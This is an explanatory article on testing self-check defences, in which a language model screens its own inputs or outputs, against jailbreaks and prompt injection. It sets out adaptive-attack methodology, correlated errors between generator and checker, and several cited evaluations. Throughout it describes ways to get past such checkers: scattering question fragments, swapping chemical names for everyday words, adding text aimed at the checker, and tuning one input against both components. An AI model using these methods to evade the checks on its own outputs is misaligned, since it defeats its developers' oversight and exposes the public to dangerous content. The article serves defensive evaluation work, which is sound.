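# Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in tests of defences that use the model itself

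## Defences in which a model checks itself

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. This training works well against direct requests but less well against people who search for a wording that gets past it, so developers add further defences. In one family of these defences, the developer shows the same model a text, asks whether the text is harmful, and uses the answer to decide what the user sees.

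In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in outside data, such as a web page or an email, and these turn the model away from its user's task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker works against. A jailbreak works against the model designer's intent, and the harm usually lies in content that is dangerous to the public. A prompt injection works against the user's intent and harms particular people, through leaked private data, altered files or unauthorised emails.

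### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical, and wraps the request in a story to try to get past the refusal training. The text goes to the *generator*, the model that answers the user or carries out the task. The generator may refuse, in which case the attack fails. If it complies, the *checker*, the component that decides whether an input or output goes through, determines whether the user receives the instructions or a stock refusal. The generator and checker, working together as deployed, make up the *pipeline*. The same arrangement is used against prompt injection, where the input also includes an outside document and the thing to stop is often an action, such as sending an email.

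In a *self-check*, the checker is the generator itself, another copy of it, or a reading of its internal states. Other checkers include keyword lists and small classifiers trained for the purpose. The simplest self-check is a second call to the same model with a yes-or-no question. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, gives developers example prompts of this kind, one for screening user messages and another for screening the model's replies. Other self-checks plant a hidden answer that the model should still return, or read its activations, the numbers it computes to produce its next word.

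### Where the checker reads

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) distinguish checkers that read only the input, only the output, or both. This choice largely determines how much compute the check takes, and it also determines how much of the attacker's text the checker reads.

Checking only the input saves computation, because the checker has less text to read and the generator need not run when a prompt is blocked. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested the same detection models on inputs and on outputs, and found that checking the output consistently added more delay. *SelfDefend* (2024) describes how to save further time by running the input check alongside the generator. The checker can be the same model as the generator, though the paper recommends a dedicated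 one.

The drawback of an input-only checker is that it is exposed to the attacker's exact words, which the generator also reads. It must also judge a request before there is any answer to examine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through harmless-looking material and left the generator to reassemble them, so the input contained no intact question for a checker to detect.

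An output-only checker reads the generator's answer but never sees the user's message. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may make the checker harder to attack. That is plausible, but the protection is partial, because the attacker still influences what the generator writes and can ask it to include text meant for the checker. An answer can also look innocent without the question. Cunningham's team found attackers who got a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with everyday words, so that only someone who had read the question could tell what the answer was about. The pipeline may also discard text the generator has already written, and the user waits longer unless the checker reads the answer in pieces as it arrives.

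A checker that reads input and output together has the best chance against both tricks. It also takes the most time and compute, since it must wait for the answer and then read everything, and the attacker's text can reach it through either the input or the output. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of the added context, though with separately trained classifiers and not with self-checks. Their older system paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The newer one used a single classifier for the whole exchange and needed about 50% more compute. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. A vulnerability counted as serious if, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The newer system's rate was roughly half the older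 one's, but this is weak evidence of an improvement, because the older rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in the same number of queries.

NVIDIA gives two example prompts for checking outputs. The short one includes only the model's reply, while the longer one has a fuller list of rules and also includes the user's message. A developer who switches from the short prompt to the longer one gives the checker useful context, but may not notice that the change also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

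### Why the idea is attractive

A self-check needs no training data, no fine-tuning and no second model to maintain. A developer writes a prompt and pays for another call.

That call takes extra compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a pair of trained classifiers, one on inputs and one on outputs, added a 23.7% overhead to running the model they guarded. A self-check that uses a full-sized copy of the generator has that large model process the text again. If the model reasons at length before answering, producing the verdict also takes a lot of compute. NVIDIA's software by default allows 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the reasoning and the yes or no together, and blocks the message if the model runs out before giving a visible answer. The company also advises developers to use a purpose-built safety model if theirs does not follow the checking prompt reliably.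 A self-check therefore saves effort in setup, and it saves the most for people who could not have trained a classifier.

One reason to have a model check its own output is that it may recognise as harmful what someone has induced it to write. A language model continues text, so an answer that begins by agreeing to a request tends to go on agreeing. A jailbreak can exploit this by getting the model to agree in its first few words. When the model is asked to check the finished answer, it has no earlier agreement to stay consistent with.

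Work on the internals of language models gives this hope some support. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's instruction, the models' internal states grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed formatting that follows every instruction, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. At the earlier point, harmful instructions that the models went on to accept were still grouped with those they refused. When the researchers removed the formatting tokens, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B on plainly harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%. Refusing is therefore a separate step from recognising harm, and a rather fragile one, and some jailbreaks work by weakening it while leaving the recognition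 largely in place.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same internal signals while the model was writing its answer. One jailbreak reworded the request so that the prompt no longer registered as harmful inside the model, but the harmfulness signal returned during the answer, about as strong as in ordinary harmful text. Another jailbreak disguised the request as computer code and left a signal well below the usual level, though still distinct from that of harmless text. Recognition is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the attack. A prompted self-check can use only the model's stated verdict, which is not the same as its internal signal.

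### An early test

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest form of the idea with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both long since superseded. Each model served as generator and as checker, which gave four pairings, two of them self-checks. The checker received only the generator's output and a prompt asking whether it contained harmful content, to be answered yes or no. The researchers tried putting this question before the text and after it.

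They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from each generator. To get harmful responses from Llama 2, they mainly steered it to complete a sentence that already agreed to the request. For GPT-3.5, they presented the request as fiction, as a hypothetical or as serving a good purpose. The table gives the shares of harmful and benign responses that the checker labelled harmful.

| Checker | Writer of the text | Harmful text caught, question first | Harmful text caught, question last | Benign text blocked, question first | Benign text blocked, question last |
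|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Phute and colleagues concluded that the method cut attack success to "virtually 0", which is a fair description of GPT-3.5 as checker on these texts. For Llama 2, the results on benign text matter as much as those on harmful text. A checker that blocks four in five harmless answers deserves little credit for catching all the harmful ones, since blocking everything would also catch them. Moving the question to the end helped considerably and required nothing extra.

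The larger difficulty is how the researchers obtained the harmful texts. Llama 2 did not always produce something harmful when it continued an agreeable sentence, so they picked out the explicitly harmful responses by hand, which gave the checker clear cases. They also tried to reproduce the best-known automated attack of the day, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes it comply when added to a request. The search never converged, so they left the attack out of the study. Most important, nobody attacked the checker. Every prompt was designed to make the generator comply, and none was designed to make it word its answer so that the checker would pass it. Brown and colleagues later remarked that the study had not evaluated attacked inputs thoroughly on as many models as theirs did.

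The reported figures can still be correct, but they measure something narrower than the phrase "attack success" suggests. They measure how often the model recognises plainly harmful text as harmful when nobody wrote that text to evade a checker.

### What a success rate counts

The *attack success rate* is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker who gets a hundred tries at each target can have a 1% success rate per attempt but a very high rate per target.

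Against a pipeline, reaching the goal takes *joint success*: the generator does what the attacker wants and the checker lets it through, on the same input. Wang and colleagues write this as a conjunction. The guardrail's assessment must come out as "allow", and a judge must find that the response meets the harmful objective. That judge is the experiment's *scorer*, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. It is distinct from the checker and plays no part in the defence. For any given attack, the probability of joint success splits into two factors:

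P(joint success) = P(generator complies) × P(checker allows, given that the generator complied)

Phute's team measured only the second factor, because they started from responses in which the generator had already complied. That factor depends on the attack that produced the text, so it will differ, even for the same checker, under an attack that changes how the generator phrases its answer.

A low product can also come entirely from the first factor. In one of Wang's tests, Prompt Guard, a small classifier made by Meta, screened 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali before they reached Llama 3 8B. It let all of them through, yet the attack success rate was only 4.4%, the same as with no checker. A reader who saw only the 4.4% might well have credited Prompt Guard with it. Wang and colleagues avoid this confusion by also reporting the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through.

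A *static attack* is a fixed input collected before the defence is tested. A *generic optimised attack* is a search algorithm that the tester runs without adapting it to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker builds after the defender has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of the defence to target the whole pipeline.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than non-adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences use a wide range of techniques, so the result does not settle how self-checks in particular would fare. It does give reason to question a near-zero success rate against a self-check,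 since the rate may be low because the attack was not adapted to the defence rather than because the defence is strong.

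## Why one input can fool both the model and its checker

A checker adds protection only on inputs where the generator fails and the checker does not. Both can fail because of *exposure*, where text the attacker wrote reaches the checker and can mislead it as it misled the generator. They can also fail together because of *shared weakness*, where they have the same weights or similar training and so tend to fail on the same inputs.

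A self-check usually shares the generator's blind spots and is also exposed to the attacker's words. These two problems are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but they need different remedies. Using a different model as the checker addresses the shared blind spots, but even a model that another company trained on other data is still exposed if it reads the user's message. That exposure can be addressed by changing what the checker reads, though a copy of the generator that never sees the attacker's words still has the generator's blind spots.

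### How the attacker's text reaches the checker

An attacker can influence the checker most directly through the input, by adding passages aimed only at the checker that have no effect on the generator.

An attacker can also reach the checker through the generator's output. The generator must then comply with the harmful request and accurately reproduce the text meant for the checker, all within the length limit. More can go wrong this way, and Brown and colleagues found the method "finicky" when they tried it.

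The third route is the context that the attacker's text shares with the checker's instructions. A language model used as a checker receives the developer's question and the material to be judged as a single sequence of text. The developer can put markers around the material, but the model follows them only to the extent that it was trained to. The attacker can therefore use a passage that changes how the checker interprets its task, instead of making harmful text look harmless. A keyword filter does not have this weakness, because no sentence in the material can change its list.

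*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* shows that even models trained specifically to classify can be badly fooled.

In that 2025 evaluation, two guard models sometimes answered the request like a chat assistant instead of classifying it, writing the content they should have blocked. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The suggested explanation, still a hypothesis, is that both began as general-purpose assistants and that certain phrasings bring the old behaviour back. If so, these failures combined exposure with a shared weakness, because the attacker's text reached the checker and triggered a behaviour it had in common with the models it guards.

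Developers can make the problem worse by running the check inside the original conversation instead of in a fresh call, because the model then rereads the whole attack along with its own earlier agreement. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites tests by Tsui on 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of the models' own errors remained after self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when they came from outside. Those errors were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but the results are a good reason to run the check in a fresh call.

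In *Same Model, Different Hat*, an October 2025 report from the security vendor HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz claim that when a guardrail's checker is the same type of model as the generator, an attacker can compromise both in the same way.

### From two failure rates to one

The attacker's joint success is the pipeline's joint failure, and its probability is

P(joint failure) = P(generator fails) × P(checker passes | generator fails)

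Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmful requests. The generator answers 100 of them, and the checker, tested separately on all 1,000, passes 100, so each component fails on 10% of inputs. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. In that case, the checker passes 10% of the requests the generator answers, and the joint rate is 1%, or ten requests. If the same 100 requests defeat both components, the checker blocks none of the requests the generator answers, and the joint rate is 10%. The developer can't determine which case applies from the separate failure rates, because they are the same in both.

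The generator and its checker are likely to fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Refusal training has already stopped the easy requests, so the ones that get past the generator tend to have an odd phrasing or a well-disguised purpose. Many of them are likely to be hard for the checker too.

Han works out a similar selection effect for a chain of checks that must all accept an answer. The chance that a check passes an error, written α, varies from one error to another. Suppose that each check has a 10% chance of passing each of 50 easily caught errors and a 50% chance of passing each of 50 errors that are harder to catch. On average, the first check passes 5 of the easily caught errors and 25 of the harder ones, or 30% in all. Most of the errors that reach the second check are therefore hard to catch, so it passes 13 on average, compared with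 9 if it also passed 30% of what it received. In general, the share of errors that survive k checks is the average of α^k, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α whenever α varies and there is more than one check.

The independence formula underestimates the error rate by a factor that grows quickly with the number of checks. In one of Han's worked examples, half of the generator's answers are wrong, each check passes 30% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, the formula predicts that 0.24% of accepted answers are wrong, but the correct figure under Han's model is 4.7%, about twenty times higher. After ten checks, the formula is too low by a factor of about 3,000. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so these figures do not estimate how any real checker behaves.

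Some errors may also get past the checker every time. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 50 of those always pass, repeated checks can't reduce the error rate among accepted answers below 50 in 550, or about 9%. A developer who runs the same self-check five times and requires a unanimous verdict may gain very little. Han advises measuring a checker on the generator's own errors, since a checker can do well on errors from elsewhere and badly on these.

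### How often models share mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, come close to measuring the second factor directly, though for wrong answers rather than harmful ones. They gave six open vision-language models questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, with the image and the question but no answer key. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

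A checker that accepts almost anything would produce a high figure too, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher. If a model accepted half of the other models' errors, it would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and about 90% at the higher one.

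Another of their experiments helps to separate errors caused by shared weakness from errors caused by seeing the first answer. The researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases it produced the same error or a compatible one, even though it could not see the earlier answer. The 71.0% should not be applied to harmfulness checks, because the models were fairly small, the subject was difficult, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general questions than on medical ones. But those checks call for the same caution, because a fresh context removes only some of the first answer's influence and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

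A different model may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
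| 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

In the larger set, with other factors held constant, two models agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both fail. Two models could err independently and still choose the same wrong option every time they both erred. For a checker that answers yes or no, the measure would be useless, because two mistaken checkers have only one wrong answer to give. Such agreement still matters for checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading another, the grader marked wrong answers as right wherever it had made the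 same mistake, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two good models agree often simply by both being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

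Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If each model is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, independent models would both be right with probability 0.81 and both choose the same wrong option with probability 0.01 × 1/3, so chance agreement is about 0.813. If the two models actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. A κ of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

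The researchers then had nine models, all released in 2024, judge free-text answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this is because more accurate models should score higher, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across 130 models, more capable models from different developers were also more similar to each other.

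Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they established correlation, not causation. Neither their study nor Kim's involved an attacker, and both mostly tested academic knowledge, which is quite different from judging whether a request is dangerous. The results make it a poor default to assume that models' errors are independent, but they do not show how often an attack on one model would also defeat another.

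### What changes when someone is searching

All the rates so far describe a fixed collection of inputs. An attacker chooses the inputs, and needs only one that works.

Suppose an attacker tries random inputs from the same kind of collection against the two pipelines with joint failure rates of 1% and 10%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 29 tries against the 10% pipeline and 299 against the 1% pipeline. Full independence between generator and checker therefore makes the attack take about ten times as many tries, which is useful, but a script may still get through them in an afternoon.

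Few serious attackers would pick inputs at random. They can take an input that nearly worked, change it, and keep the changes that help. How often the model and checker both fail on the original collection of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how long the search will take. An attack can succeed if some input defeats both and the attacker can find it with the access and number of tries available. A test set may contain no such input because none exists, or because the people who wrote it weren't looking for one.

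Evidence on correlated errors is therefore better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. If a generator and checker often fail together on ordinary inputs, an attacker has many inputs to start from. Even if they rarely do, there may still be inputs that fool both, either fewer of them or of a kind the test didn't cover.

Shared weights also make it easier to search for an input that fools both the generator and the checker, even if the two seldom make the same mistakes. An attacker who can download the generator also has the checker, apart from its prompt, and can test attacks on both in private. If the checker is a separate model with secret weights, the attacker has to learn about it through the deployed system, where each attempt may be slow, costly or visible to the defender.

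### Writing an answer and judging one

However, an input that fools the model may not fool its checker, even though both use the same weights. The input has to make the generator produce a harmful answer, often a long one, and also make the checker, which has a different prompt, return a short verdict such as "no". An attacker who tunes the input only for the harmful answer has done nothing to secure that verdict.

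Some experiments support the idea that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for harmful and "No" for harmless, so that a verdict of harm would not resemble a refusal. They then altered the model's internal states. Shifting these states in the direction associated with harmfulness made the model call harmless requests harmful, while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally did not change its verdict. An attack that only suppresses refusal could therefore leave a checker's judgement intact. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers, and saw this pattern in five model families.

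The separation also appears in text that models write. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes reasoning models that identify a risk while thinking through a request, then revise or override that assessment and give an unsafe answer. A checker asked only for the assessment might have stopped the unsafe answer, but a checker that reasons at length might also override its first judgement.

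Brown's team reached a similar view after observing that inputs tuned against the generator alone seldom got past the same model when it acted as the checker.

How much protection comes from giving the checker a different task depends on what the attack changes and how different the task really is. Zhao's team found that persuasive rewordings sometimes made the model register a harmful request as harmless. The checker relies on the same judgement, so there is good reason to expect such an input to fool it too. Jin and colleagues found that asking a model to solve the same problem again mostly reproduced the error. They did better by having the model identify a specific visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. Without changing the model, this cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the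 best alternative that hid the proposed answer.

If an input tuned against the generator fails to fool the checker, the attacker can tune the next one against both. This search is harder because a change that helps against one component may make the input less effective against the other. A test that tunes inputs only against the generator doesn't measure how much harder it is.

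## What makes an attack adaptive

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, cipher designers assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works, so the secrecy of a message should depend only on a key that its owner can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small secret if there is an efficient way to replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. For example, the secret may be a random number that the system draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed vector that the system adds to every output, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

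For a self-check, the design includes the checker's prompt. Some developers will use a published prompt, such as one of NVIDIA's examples. A developer who writes a private prompt can replace it if it leaks, but the model stays the same, so an attack that worked against the old prompt may well work against the new one.

### Detectors of manipulated images

Much of the thinking about adaptive attacks comes from image recognition. An *adversarial example* is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had little success, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. An attacker then had to fool both the classifier and the detector with one image, which is much like attacking a generator and its checker together.

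Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. They used three levels of attacker knowledge, which they took from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

- An attacker with no knowledge is unaware that there is a detector. The tester alters images to fool the bare classifier, then counts how many the detector catches.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The tester trains a substitute on separate data, attacks that, and tries the resulting images on the real system.
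- An attacker with full knowledge has the detector and all its parameters. The tester searches for images that fool the classifier and the detector together.

One of the ten defences retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra label for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. An attacker with limited knowledge succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended classifier. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than for an undefended classifier.

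For another defence, where the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner had to combine the two networks into one target. Write Z_F(x)_i for the classifier's score for label i on image x, and Z_D(x) for the detector's score, which is positive when the detector judges the image to be altered. They added an imaginary label, "altered", with the score

(Z_D(x) + 1) × max_i Z_F(x)_i

When Z_D(x) is positive, the "altered" label scores higher than any real label, so the combined system outputs "altered"; when it is negative, the system outputs the highest-scoring real label. A standard attack that pushes the combined system towards a chosen wrong label must therefore evade the detector too, and it succeeded 100% of the time.

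The same construction did badly against a third detector, which switched parts of the network off at random and measured how much the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's measure of variation was badly scaled for their search method, so they dropped the combined score and designed a different objective. They eventually evaded all ten detectors, although two made the attack noticeably harder on simple images. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the third detector stops most adaptive attacks.

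Some later papers cited the 2017 study as a reason to test against attackers with no knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues call such a test "an absolute bare-minimum". They say the 2017 study included it only to show that some detectors failed even this test, and that its authors regret not making this clear.

### The 2018 definition

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence. Only the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, limits what the attacker may do. They think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and query the model.

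An attack stops being adaptive if the defender changes the defence after seeing the results, and someone then has to build a new attack using knowledge of the changed defence. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. A defender who keeps adjusting a defence until it stops one attack has, in effect, trained on the test data.

Athalye and colleagues had good reason to insist that an attacker know the defence. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to the image would most help the attack. Of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference, seven relied on making this calculation useless or misleading. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. Using methods suited to each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated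 six of the seven completely and one partially.

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

A tester who has run several attacks can report the success rate of the best one. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking each input separately and counting the defence as beaten there if any of the attacks beat it. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the defence holds when attack a starts from input x, and 0 if it fails. The two ways of scoring the defence are then

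Best single attack: min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ]

Worst case per input: mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

The second score can never be higher than the first. The outer step in the second formula has to be a mean, because with a maximum the defence would get a perfect score as soon as one input survived every attack.

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 inputs, and each succeeds on a different 20. The best single attack has a success rate of 20%, but at least one attack succeeds on 60 of the inputs, so the per-input rate is 60%. If all three attacks had succeeded on the same 20 inputs, both rates would be 20%. A reader who sees only the three separate rates can't tell these two cases apart.

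Carlini and colleagues report that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the per-input figure. Their experience was with images, where one well-designed attack may succeed on nearly every input. The same is less likely to be true of jailbreaks that use quite different tricks, such as a fictional story and an optimised string of characters.

For a pipeline, the tester must count an input as beaten only if a single attack both got the generator to comply and got the answer past the checker. If one attack got the generator to comply but the checker blocked the answer, and another got past the checker but the generator refused, the defence held both times. As with any rate per target, the tester should also state how many attempts each input received.

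### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers quickly took up the advice to use adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been evaluated this way, and got around every one. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the new attack worked, and those of the other did not reply. Because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, the result is not an estimate of how many defences in general would fail, but it does show that reviewers at a major conference can accept an adaptive evaluation that is far too weak.

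One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and measured how the classifier's scores changed. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had tried an attack that accounted for the noise, but it produced images on which the classifier was abnormally confident, which the detector could also detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image with a different label. When their search also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of the images.

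Another defence blended each image with several others before classifying it. The classifier was right on 63.4% of images when the attacker ignored the defence and on roughly 57% under the developers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues took the small gap as a warning, because an attacker who knows the defence should nearly always do much better than one who doesn't. In the released code, the adaptive attack merely averaged several alterations, each from an attack that had not worked well. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the search itself, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same classifier's 42.5% without the defence.

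The developers of a defence that combined a classifier with a separate detector for each label made a subtler mistake. They "seemed to have done everything right", according to the study, and their attack took both the classifier and the detectors into account. But once the classifier had chosen a wrong label, only that label's detector could reject the image, and the attack also spent effort on the detectors for all the other wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label and its detector. This lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images.

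Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. The earlier testers had often reused an attack adapted to a previous defence, or had chosen an objective that did not match what the attacker needed. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 language-model defences, which suggests that the same problem with testing carried over from images to text.

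### Five questions to ask of an attack

The word "adaptive" in a paper is thus a poor guide to how hard anyone tried to break the defence. It is more useful to ask what the attacker knew and did:

1. Does the attacker know the design of the defence, including how the checker reaches its verdict?
2. Does the attack's objective include getting past the checker as well as getting the generator to comply?
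3. Does the attacker get feedback from the whole pipeline?
4. When the attack fails, does the attacker find out why and change the method?
5. When the defender changes the defence, does the attacker construct a new attack?

The table applies these questions to four common kinds of attack. In a *transferred attack*, the attacker builds the input against a substitute model and then tries it on the real target. A *tailored attack* is designed for the particular defence.

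| Attack | Knows the design | Objective includes the checker | Feedback from the pipeline | Revises the method | New attack after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | No | No | No |
| Transferred | Sometimes | Only if the substitute has a checker | No | Only on the substitute | Only with a new substitute |
| Generic optimised | No | Only if aimed at the whole pipeline | Only if aimed at the whole pipeline | No | Runs the same search again |
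| Tailored | Yes | Yes | As far as the threat model allows | Yes | Yes |

Only a tailored attack can meet the full definition of an adaptive attack, and a carelessly tailored one may not. Generic optimised attacks cause the most confusion because they may revise their input thousands of times, which makes them look adaptive. But the fourth question is about the attack's method, which stays the same however long the search runs. How long the search should run is a separate question about search budgets.

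An attack can also stop being adaptive. If someone saves the inputs from an attack tailored to one defence and tries them on another, those inputs are static, however much work went into making them.

### SelfDefend's adaptive tests

*SelfDefend*, a 2024 defence that runs an input check alongside the generator, is a useful case because its developers ran several quite different attacks that they call adaptive. The checker reads the user's message with one of two prompts. The direct prompt instructs it to quote any part of the message that breaks the safety rules. The intent prompt instructs it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary. If the checker outputs "No", the user receives the generator's answer.

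SelfDefend's developers began with true self-checks. When GPT-4 both answered and checked, using the direct prompt, ten kinds of jailbreak succeeded on an average of 5.0% of prompts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4 alone. None of those jailbreaks targeted the checker. The developers then trained two dedicated checkers, one for each prompt, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on GPT-4's verdicts. The adaptive tests covered only these two checkers, so they don't show how GPT-4 would have done as its own checker. All of these models are long out of date.

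In one test, the developers ran three automated search tools against the whole pipeline. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request based on the target's replies, and LLM-Fuzzer makes random changes to existing jailbreak prompts. The developers also tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, in place of the checker. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, averaged over four generators: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

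| Checker | PAIR | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 36.5% | 35.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 29.3% | 28.8% | 27.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.0% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| SelfDefend, direct | 22.5% | 21.0% | 8.8% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 23.0% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

SelfDefend's checkers did better than the first two versions of Llama Guard and only a little better than the third. In an earlier test, the developers ran the same three tools, PAIR, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, against the generators alone, then tried the resulting prompts on the pipeline. With the direct checker, the average success rates were 14.0% for PAIR, 17.8% for TAP and 1.8% for LLM-Fuzzer. Aiming the tools at the whole pipeline raised all three averages, and PAIR's rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 7% to 22%. This supports the idea that feedback from the checker helps an attacker, though changes of a few points could easily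 be chance.

In terms of the five questions, this test included the checker in the objective and gave the attacker feedback from the whole pipeline. But its optimised attacks were generic. The tools did not make use of how SelfDefend works, and the paper does not describe any change of method after failures.

In a second test, the attacker used knowledge of the defence's design to try to defeat both the generator, Llama 2 7B, and the checker with a single prompt. The attacker worked on each component separately, and one goal was to make the checker answer "No". The tools included GCG, the gradient-based search that Phute's team had failed to get working, and RLbreaker, which learns by trial and error how to rewrite prompts. The last column is the second factor in the formula for joint success and is calculated from the two columns before it.

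| Checker | Search tool | Generator complied | Joint success | Checker allowed, given compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GCG | 43% | 32% | 74% |
| Direct | RLbreaker | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Direct | LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 11% | 14% |
| Intent | GCG | 47% | 4% | 9% |
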